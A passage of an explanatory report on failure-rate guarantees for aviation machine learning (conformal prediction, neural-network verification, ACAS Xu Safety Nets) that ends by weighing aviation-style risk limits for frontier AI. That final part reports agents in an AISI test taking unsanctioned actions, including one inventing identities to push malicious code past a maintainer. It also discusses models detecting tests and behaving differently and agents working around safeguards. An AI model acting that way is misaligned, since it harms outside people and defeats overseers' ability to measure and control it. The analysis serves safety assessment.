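Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group of inputs that makes up at least a share s of the total. A simple method is to keep the overall miss rate at or below α × s, which keeps the miss rate within each such group at or below α. For a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ in any condition that affects one approach in a hundred, the team would calibrate for 10⁻⁷ overall, which takes 10 million approaches. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better than this if the groups can be arbitrary. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control*, a 2025 paper, is one of several on more attainable targets between average coverage and coverage for each individual input.

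The problem is easier for conditions that the team names in advance. For example, the team can calibrate a separate threshold on foggy approaches alone, provided that the airplane can reliably recognize fog. For α = 10⁻⁵, this requires 99,999 foggy approaches. If one approach in a hundred is foggy, a fleet would again have to make about 10 million approaches in ordinary operation to collect them, so the team saves time only by seeking out fog.

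### Graded losses, changed conditions and time

Split conformal prediction counts a miss of one meter and a miss of 300 meters alike. *Conformal Risk Control*, a 2022 paper, generalizes the method to losses of different sizes, such as the fraction of the runway that lies outside a detector's box. If B is the largest possible loss, the team picks the smallest margin for which

n/(n + 1) × (average calibration loss) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

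*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the resulting guarantee that, for losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss on a new example is at most α, again on average over calibration sets and inputs. With 999 examples, B = 1 and α = 0.01, the average calibration loss must be no more than about 0.9%. The second term again sets a minimum sample size, since it alone exceeds α if n is too small. The average also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. Boxes that always cut off a thousandth of the runway have the same average loss as boxes that miss the whole runway once in a thousand images.

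The proof requires that a wider margin never increases the loss. This is true of the fraction of the runway outside the box, but the next stage's error in locating the runway's corners may grow if the box is very large. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that if the loss can rise as the margin widens, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, B. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to replace the loss at each margin with the largest loss at that margin or any wider one. But if the loss climbs back to 5% for very wide boxes, the team cannot guarantee an expected loss below 5%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, which is roughly how little the chosen setting depends on any single example.

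All of these guarantees fail if conditions in service differ from those in calibration. Kasa and Taylor (2023) tested several conformal methods on large image datasets and found that performance fell greatly when conditions changed, violating the guarantees. When some classes were much rarer than others, coverage also fell below the guaranteed level for many classes.

If the mix of conditions is all that has changed, the team can correct for it by weighting the calibration scores, much as importance sampling weights test results. Suppose 1% of 10,000 calibration approaches were in glare, but 5% of approaches in service are. Each score from glare then counts five times, which raises the smallest usable α for an approach in glare from about 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. The team also has to know the new mix and have examples of every condition in it.

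Methods for time series adjust the threshold as results come in. One simple rule is

new α = old α + γ × (target α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the last interval missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. After a miss, α falls and the next interval widens. The long-run share of misses approaches the target in whatever order the data arrive, but slowly. After T steps, the guarantee is accurate only to about 1/(γT). With γ = 0.01 and a year of landings by the advisory fleet, that is 5 × 10⁻⁴, fifty times the limit for a major condition.

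The rule also needs the true position after every landing, which engineers could reconstruct from recordings. Because the rule changes the system's behavior in service, the FAA and EASA might exclude it along with components that keep learning after approval.

### Experiments with runway images

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues applied the method to two small runway detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025). They trained both on 11,546 synthetic images from the LARD runway dataset and used a test set of 2,315 real and synthetic images for the conformal experiments. In their intended landing system, software crops the image to the detector's box, a second stage finds the runway's corners in the crop, and a third calculates the airplane's position. If the box cuts off two of the four corners, the position becomes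 unreliable.

The detectors scored 97% and 98% average precision on the test set by the usual measure, which accepts a box if it overlaps the true one enough. When Zouzou and colleagues also required the box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%.

They then widened the boxes, using a separate threshold for each side. One version added a fixed number of pixels, and the other a proportion of the box's width or height. The target coverage was 70%.

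| Detector and margin | Boxes that contained the whole runway | Average margin per side, in pixels | Average increase in box size |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 | 16% |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 | 13% |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 | 13% |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 | 11% |

Size here is the square root of the area. Coverage exceeded the target because each side was allowed 7.5% misses, a quarter of the permitted total, and a box that misses on two sides counts as only one miss. The stricter score, which also requires sufficient overlap, rose to between 53% and 57%.

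This is a large improvement for a few pixels per side, and it makes the boxes much more useful to the next stage. But it is weak evidence for a failure budget, because a 70% target lets three boxes in ten cut off part of the runway. Stricter targets would need far more data. With four thresholds, α = 10⁻⁵ requires about 400,000 calibration images. Even if all 2,315 test images were independent and used for calibration, α could not go below 0.17%.

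Zouzou and colleagues also calculated their scores from detected boxes matched to real runways, so the coverage does not include runways the detector missed. A manufacturer would need a separate budget for those misses.

In *Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks*, Scheerer, Take and Klamroth (2024) use conformal prediction to derive a lower bound on a trained network's reliability. Pai contrasts this bottom-up method with his own top-down one.

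Coverage and set size together do limit a classifier's error rate. If each set includes the network's favorite answer, that answer can be wrong only if the set misses the truth or contains more than one answer:

P(favorite answer is wrong) ≤ α + P(set has more than one answer)

If α = 0.001 and 2% of the sets contain several answers, the network is right on at least 97.9% of images. An ordinary labeled test would usually give a tighter bound. But if the system does not act when the set has more than one answer, it acts on a wrong answer for at most one image in a thousand.

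### When a wide interval triggers a go-around

A landing system could use an interval in the same way, continuing the approach while the whole interval lay within safe limits and going around when the interval became too wide. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based landing, includes conformal prediction among the methods that discard outputs that are too uncertain.

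The basic interval can't serve this purpose, because its width is the same for every image. The network has to estimate its own uncertainty, and the team uses the error divided by that estimate as the score. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the airplane may continue if the interval is no wider than ±10 meters. In clear air, with an estimated uncertainty of 1.5 meters, the interval is ±6 meters and the airplane continues. In haze, with an estimated uncertainty of 5 meters, it is ±20 meters and the airplane goes around.

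An unsafe position then goes undetected only if the true position lies outside the interval, which happens on at most a fraction α of approaches. Engineers could enter α in the fault tree. With α = 10⁻³ and an independent safeguard that fails one time in a hundred, the combined failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ per approach, the limit for a major condition. For this α, the team needs at least 999 calibration approaches, or about 3,000 to be 95% confident that the threshold it installs meets the target.

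However, α is a share of all approaches, including those the system abandons. If it abandons half of them, up to 2 in 1,000 of the approaches it continues could have a misleading position. The worst case is an image for which the network's position estimate is wrong and its uncertainty estimate is too low, because the interval is then narrow and nothing triggers a go-around. The manufacturer would have to look for conditions in which this happens often. False alarms and the last seconds before touchdown remain a problem, as with any monitor.

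Other designs check the output without a conformal guarantee. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) trains a network to estimate the uncertainty of each point it locates on the runway. The system then rejects faulty outputs with a test adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers check whether redundant signals agree.

Conformal prediction can also set the threshold for an alarm. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) calibrate warning systems for robots so that the share of unsafe situations that occur without an alert stays below a chosen limit. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses a similar guarantee to warn test pilots. Its monitor predicts the aircraft's state a short time ahead and compares the distances to the nearest safe and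 unsafe examples on record.

Split conformal prediction needs only 99 unsafe examples to calibrate an alarm that misses 1% of unsafe situations on average. As calculated earlier, a monitor must catch about 300 failures in a row to demonstrate the same rate with 95% confidence. The conformal guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average, and neither guarantee limits false alarms. As before, provoked failures are useful only if they resemble those in service.

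An advisory system could instead show the interval to the pilot, perhaps as a band around the runway outline. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the value of such prediction sets to people is still hard to establish, because it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to a decision maker's goals. A pilot has to decide whether to continue a particular approach in particular weather, but the coverage guarantee is an average over all approaches. The manufacturer would have to test the band with pilots, including on approaches where the true runway lies outside it, before claiming that it makes the crew more likely to catch an error.

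## Proving properties of the network instead of estimating its failures

Testing, generalization bounds and conformal prediction all rely on a sample of the network's inputs, so some chance of error always remains. Engineers can eliminate that chance if they know the right answer for every input the network could receive and can check that the network always gives it. Some aircraft functions come close to meeting these conditions because their input is a few numbers instead of an image.

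### A table that defines the right answer

ACAS X is a new family of collision avoidance systems, and ACAS Xu is the version for drones. Its developers modeled encounters between two aircraft and calculated a table of scores for each piece of advice, such as "turn left", in each situation on a grid. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the table and issues the advice with the best score.

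The table is too large for today's aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original calculation fills hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal part of ACAS Xu still exceeds 2 gigabytes after a 180-fold reduction, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table.

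The table gives the right answer for every situation on the grid, and no such table exists for runway images. The network only has to memorize the table, not generalize from a sample, so developers can train and test it on the same data.

### How a verifier proves a property

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property for all inputs in a given range. For ACAS Xu, one such property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying toward the drone. The verifier searches for an input that violates the property, and if it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

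This is possible because many networks consist of simple pieces. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose a network receives a number x between −1 and 1, has two neurons, and outputs their sum:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so the simplest upper bound on y is 2, which is too high to prove this. The verifier splits the range at zero. If x is zero or positive, the second neuron outputs 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and y is also at most 1. These cases cover every x, so y never exceeds 1.5, even for values that nobody tested.

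The network is linear within each case, so standard methods can analyze it exactly. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons, can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, a verifier that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made the problem manageable for small networks by splitting neurons into cases only when necessary. The best current tools calculate tighter bounds, so they need fewer splits, and they check many cases at once on graphics processors.

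Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex took from seconds to days to check each one, and some checks never finished. The same properties are now a standard problem in an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 questions. In 2026, three tools answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

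### How far today's verifiers scale

The table shows the best result by any tool on some of the competition's problems. A question counts as answered if the tool proved the property or found a valid counterexample.

| Task | Size of the networks | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 weights, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Safety of simple control systems in every state | 1,000 to 4,000 weights, 2 to 6 inputs | 12 of 12 |
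| Remaining life of an aircraft part, from sensor data | 60,000 to 262,000 weights, 400 to 800 inputs | 62 of 62 |
| Photographs in 100 classes, with small changes to the pixels | 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, 3,072 inputs | 160 of 200 |
| Difficult questions about image classifiers trained to be easy to verify | Six classifiers of small photographs | 38 of 60 |

Collins Aerospace supplied the problem about aircraft parts. Its properties include monotonicity, which means that when a sensor reading changes in one direction, the estimated life may move only in the expected direction. Seven tools resolved all 62 questions, so verification already works for some realistic aviation networks with sensor inputs. The tools can do better on photographs than their results suggest, because the people who set those problems removed many of the easy questions.

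Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer in more than 3,000. Vibecheck, which came second and gave none, was written in two months with an AI coding assistant. A manufacturer would need evidence that its verifier is reliable, or proofs checkable by a simpler program. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require checkable proofs eventually.

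The ten ACAS Xu properties also cover only part of what the networks do. A network could satisfy all ten and still advise a left turn in a situation where the table specifies a right turn.

### Safety Nets

A Safety Net deals with these remaining disagreements. Developers compare the network with the original table and store every situation where the network is wrong, with the right advice, in a small lookup table. In flight, the system consults the lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The system then gives no wrong advice on the grid even if the network is poor, but a poor network needs a larger lookup table.

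Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They tested 120 combinations of network depth, width, neuron type and training target, training each five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons each worked best. Training the networks to choose the best advice, instead of reproducing every score, reduced the typical number of errors at least tenfold.

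| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers and neurons per layer | 3 layers of 100 | 5 layers of 100 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of grid points wrong | 0.35% | 2.23% |
| Grid points in the lookup tables | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of all lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

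The error rates are surprising because the same paper reports that a typical network for climbs made far fewer errors than a typical network for turns. A few poor networks among the nine could have raised the average, but the paper does not explain the difference.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 gibibytes that a system based on the ACAS Xu table would need, but their simplified systems cover far fewer situations, so the comparison is not like for like. One byte can store the best advice for a grid point, so plain tables would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs, both smaller than the Safety Nets. The study therefore shows how to guarantee correct advice, but does not show a saving in memory. A saving is more plausible for the real ACAS Xu, which the researchers estimate would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system.

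### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original table-based systems interpolate between scores. The grid for turns has a point every 9 degrees, so the system treats an intruder at a bearing of 4 degrees as if it were straight ahead. At long range, the points are 8,000 feet apart in distance. Rounding can change the advice wherever the best turn changes.

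In an earlier version from 2021, Damour and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing a small part of the ACAS Xu domain into 304,000 boxes and using verifiers, including Reluplex, to check the network's advice throughout each box. They stored the boxes that failed. Their proof covers the space between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

The simplified system for turns also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots. The ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots.

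Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid point satisfies or partly addresses 11 objectives in EASA's concept paper. The main ones are:

| EASA objective | Argument from the complete check |
|---|---|
| Provide a generalization bound (LM-04) | The gap is exactly zero on the grid |
| Verify the trained network against its requirements (LM-10) | The table is the requirement, and the check covers every entry |
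| Verify the installed network against its requirements (IMP-11) | The same check covers the complete component |
| Verify stability and robustness (LM-12, LM-13) | The check includes every edge and corner case on the grid, and a range check detects inputs outside the domain |

The argument is strong for the first two rows. For the third, engineers have to run the check on the aircraft's computer, but the researchers ran it on a workstation. The argument is weaker for the fourth, because detecting an input outside the domain does not determine what the aircraft should do next. The researchers also devised the mapping themselves, and they do not report that EASA has accepted it.

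### Why a runway detector is harder

A runway detector has no complete specification to check, because nobody can define a runway in terms of pixel values. Engineers can still prove narrower properties. The most common is local robustness, which means that the network's answer for one labeled image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

Even these proofs often fail. The competition report describes a network trained to make them easier, which classified 83.5% of test photographs correctly. When each color value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, the verifier could prove the right answer for only 66% of them.

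A successful proof also doesn't cover images outside the small range around the sample. In another competition problem, the range covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimeter. An airplane landing at 60 meters per second, with a camera taking ten images per second, moves 6 meters between images. To cover the last 5 kilometers of an approach with ranges this small, engineers would need about 250 million proofs for only one flight path in one kind of light. If the sample's original label is wrong, the proof shows only that the network is wrong throughout the range.

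Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes Prophecy, a NASA tool that finds conditions on a network's inputs under which the output probably always has a desired property, then uses a verifier to try to prove that it always does. The resulting regions don't have to be small ranges around a sample image, but someone still has to establish which real images fall inside them.

The other way replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. In one competition problem, a system steers an airplane along a taxiway. Its inputs are the airplane's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. With these inputs, engineers can state a requirement, such as a range of acceptable steering commands for each position. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and two numbers cannot represent every kind of glare,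 rain and worn paint, so the proof may not hold on the real aircraft.

### Exact arithmetic and real computers

Many verifiers model a network using exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of each calculation. If the scores for "turn left" and "turn right" are almost equal, rounding can reverse their order, so the installed network may break a property that the verifier proved. Delseny and colleagues mention floating-point effects as a concern but exclude them from their analysis. Some tools, such as PyRAT, can account for rounding.

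The competition's organizers have the same problem when they check counterexamples. They run each one on a fixed version of the software and separately categorize those that miss the required output by at most 10⁻⁴. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but does not settle which borderline counterexamples are truly valid.

Engineers can avoid the problem by running a complete check of the grid on the aircraft's computer. At the speed Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation's processor, checking the 36 million grid points for climbs and descents would take about half an hour. A computer a hundred times slower would need about two days. The engineers must also build the lookup table from this check, because a table built on another machine could omit errors that occur only on the aircraft's computer.

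### What an applicant can claim

Under existing software practice, a proof is evidence that a program meets a stated requirement. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows applicants to use formal methods in place of some testing. If the table is the requirement and the installed Safety Net reproduces it, the applicant has a good case for treating the component like conventional software. The fault tree then needs no error rate for the network, because no known wrong outputs remain. But EASA's current limit of Level C would still apply, and Christensen and colleagues warn that wrong advice from a collision avoidance system could be catastrophic.

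The proof does not reduce the parts of the failure budget that belong to other causes:

- The computer can fail, or a fault can corrupt a stored weight.
- A sensor or radio message can give the wrong position for the intruder, so the system gives the right advice for the wrong situation.
- The aircraft can meet a situation outside the domain.

The table can also be wrong, because its developers based it on a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. A mistake in the table would be an error in the requirements, as in the 737 MAX, and a network that reproduces the table perfectly would reproduce the mistake too.

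When a proof covers only some of the inputs, its value for the failure budget depends on how often the others occur:

P(wrong output) ≤ P(input outside the proved region)

For a runway detector with proofs around a few thousand sample images, almost every new image lies outside the proved region, so the limit is close to 1 and engineers still have to demonstrate the network's whole budget by other means. For a collision avoidance network, the limit could be very low. But to support a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour with this limit alone, engineers would have to show that aircraft leave the proved region less than once per billion flight hours, which again requires statistics from real flights.

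## Proposals to set such targets for general-purpose AI

Some researchers have proposed numerical risk limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and cite aviation as a model. They propose this although a general-purpose language model accepts any text, while a collision avoidance network receives a few numbers and chooses among a few pieces of advice. When the language model works as an agent, it also carries out long tasks by itself with a web browser, a command line and other tools.

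### Limits on risk and limits on capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Its examples include the FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour and a British nuclear rule that a yearly risk of death above 10⁻⁴ is unacceptable for a member of the public. A threshold for AI might be that releasing a model must not raise the likelihood of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points.

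In 2024 they found that AI companies did not appear to have such limits. Companies instead used capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold needs additional safeguards.

Aviation's number can't simply be reused for general-purpose AI, because industries set different limits on acceptable risk. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year. The right number also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators once limited each of three dangers of a rocket launch to 30 × 10⁻⁶, then replaced these limits with a combined limit of 10⁻⁴, which is about the sum of the three.

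*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce the estimates. In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear and aerospace engineers combine the failure rates of components along each path to an accident. Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that this works for a neural network, because nobody can divide one into parts with known failure rates. They compare the task to modeling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Their assessors therefore place each risk in a broad band, typically an order of magnitude wide, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind it. The written record makes the estimates easier to challenge, but they still rest on expert judgment rather than demonstrated failure rates.

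In guaranteed-safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, developers would write a mathematical model of the world and a specification of acceptable outcomes. A verifier would then prove that the AI system meets the specification in that model, possibly with a bound on the probability of failure. Wisakanto and colleagues agree that provable assurances would be the most dependable kind. But the world model could be wrong, like the ACAS X table in the last section, and it would have to be much larger for an agent on the internet than for two aircraft.

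### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough. A safety case may include a failure rate, but it does not have to.

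OpenAI adopted the idea after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

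The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover training but not deployment. They call for live monitoring, tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and stronger sandboxes, the closed environments where agents run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. These measures resemble development assurance more than a failure budget, because they don't produce a probability of failure.

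OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It also said that the company was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Wisakanto and colleagues raise two objections to safety cases. Developers may define the context so narrowly that they leave out the most serious risks, and one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. Aviation has the second problem too, as when Boeing wrongly assumed how pilots would respond to MCAS.

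### What the aviation method needs

An aviation team starts with a list of the aircraft's functions, but a general-purpose model has no such list, although a product built on it may. For example, a developer could define a coding agent's function as editing the files in one project. That definition helps only if the agent stays within it, and in the tests described below, some agents given a technical puzzle tried to deceive strangers on the internet.

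Next, the team needs to identify the failure conditions. Wisakanto and colleagues do this by tracing how a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use could each lead to harm. They accept that some risks will remain unknown and recommend a generous margin for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had not captured and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ was based on the assumption that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions, and nobody can confidently make a similar assumption for a frontier model.

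The probability target also needs a unit of exposure. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months might suit AI companies, but note that a terrorist may need several years to develop a biological weapon. A yearly limit covers everything a model does, so a team would have to divide it among individual runs. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁴ per year and customers start a million runs a day. The budget is then

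10⁻⁴ ÷ 365,000,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹³ per run

and it shrinks further as the product becomes more popular. An airplane's target does not depend on how many copies the manufacturer sells.

Runs also differ in length far more than flights do. OpenAI notes that persistent models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If an agent has an 8% chance of taking an unsanctioned action in one run, and the risk is constant throughout, a run ten times as long has a 57% chance. A limit per hour has a similar problem, because a faster computer lets the agent take more actions in each hour. A limit per task is easier to understand, but "fix this typo" and "find a way into this network" would both count as one task.

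The input distribution is also less stable than in aviation. Airports change slowly, and the weather does not depend on where a runway detector fails. But people who want to misuse a language model search for its weaknesses, and once one of them publishes a prompt that works, an input that almost never occurred can become common within a day. In Pai's formula, Pr(x) then changes because the network fails on x. The inputs also change when developers connect their models to new tools.

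Finally, the method multiplies failure probabilities only when the safeguards are independent. OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards, including sandboxes and monitoring, so that it depends less on any single one. These layers are useful, but an agent pursuing a goal may work around more than one of them. A neural network on an aircraft can share a blind spot with its monitor, but it does not search for that blind spot.

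### Ten runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published figures that could serve as a failure rate. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which AISI gave agents based on seven models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. The agents also had access to the real internet to download tools. The report states that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents used this access to take unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

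In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The rate is 10 ÷ 122, or 8.2% per run. With the exact binomial method, the 95% confidence interval is 4.0% to 14.6%. AISI reports how many runs used each of the two models involved and that only one of the ten runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rates can be separated:

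| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The average of 8.2% therefore depends on the mix of models and on what counts as an event. AISI counted 19 separate actions, or 0.16 per run.

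Even these intervals are too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages, accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs were therefore equivalent to only 40 independent ones, and three of those 40 contained unsanctioned actions, the interval would be 1.6% to 20%.

More independent runs would still not give the rate in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, and had chosen a difficult task that involved attacking a network, whereas most customers ask for quite different work. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering either. If the classifiers stopped 99 of every 100 such runs, the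 rate would fall to about 0.08%, but AISI did not measure how many they would stop.

The figure also counts attempts, whereas the FAA classifies failures by their effects. To convert the figure into the probability of a failure condition, a team would need to know how often such attempts succeed. AISI notes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

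The result is still important evidence that the behavior can occur. An aviation team would use it to add a failure condition to its list and a safeguard to its design. AISI is doing something similar by tightening its network controls and monitoring evaluations as they run.

### When a model recognizes a test

All the statistical methods in earlier sections assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as it would in service under the same conditions. This holds for a runway detector, which cannot recognize a test, but a language model may detect that a company is fictional or a task artificial and then behave differently. Wisakanto and colleagues report that testers have more difficulty provoking failures in models that can detect tests and adapt to them.

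Suppose a model recognizes 90% of test runs as tests and never misbehaves in those, but behaves in the other 10% as it would in service. Normally, 3,000 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Here only 300 of the runs are informative, so they support an upper bound of only 1 in 100. If the model recognizes 99% of the tests, the bound rises to about 1 in 10. If it recognizes all of them, successful runs provide no evidence about its behavior in service, however many there are.

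Importance sampling cannot correct for this, because testers may have no runs in which the model believes that its actions are real. They can give runs in glare less weight because they also have runs without glare.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI cannot yet determine when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed that they were in a fictional scenario, and its analysis so far gives "a mixed picture". The 8% could be too high if the agents thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, because they might have behaved better toward someone they knew to be real. It could also be too low, if they suspected that someone was watching.

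OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognize tests and set thresholds that block a run. Developers can count the runs in which a model writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. This count is a minimum, since a model may recognize a test without writing that it does. The guidelines also recommend hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that the model does not learn to evade monitors that read its reasoning.

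The alternative is to measure behavior in use. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including all internal deployments with tools. As with a runway detector, the monitoring records omit any failures that the monitor misses. The records also don't exist until a model is in use, so they can't justify its first release.

### Numbers or capabilities

Koessler and colleagues still see good reasons for numerical limits. A company that sets its limit in advance cannot decide after an assessment that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets the company compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons and spend its safety budget where the money reduces risk most. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to find better safeguards.

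Koessler and colleagues' main objection to using risk limits directly is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and the estimates depend on judgment, so a company under pressure to release a model can choose assumptions that keep it below the limit. Regulators might have to make their own estimates to check the company's. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions about particular models. If risk estimates improve, the limits could be used more directly.

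Capability thresholds are already common in company policy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they also set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are inadequate. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls on Congress to make capability-based rules mandatory.

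Such capability thresholds are easier to apply because testers can observe what a model does. But testing can only establish the minimum a model can do, since it may have abilities that the testers failed to bring out. A capability also does not determine how likely harm is, and the word "sufficiently" does not specify how much risk may remain. Two companies could therefore use the same wording and accept very different levels of risk.

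OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) proposed more measurable limits. The Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reports that the limits would rely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Before a model crossed a limit, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model.

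Perplexity is a numerical measure of capability, not of the probability of harm. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The published values come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

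A numerical target is more practical when the product is narrow and the failure is common enough to measure. For example, a company could set a limit that its coding agent must delete files outside the assigned project in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and check this against 3,000 independent, randomly chosen tasks from actual use. The company would have to examine the files, because the agent's report could be wrong.
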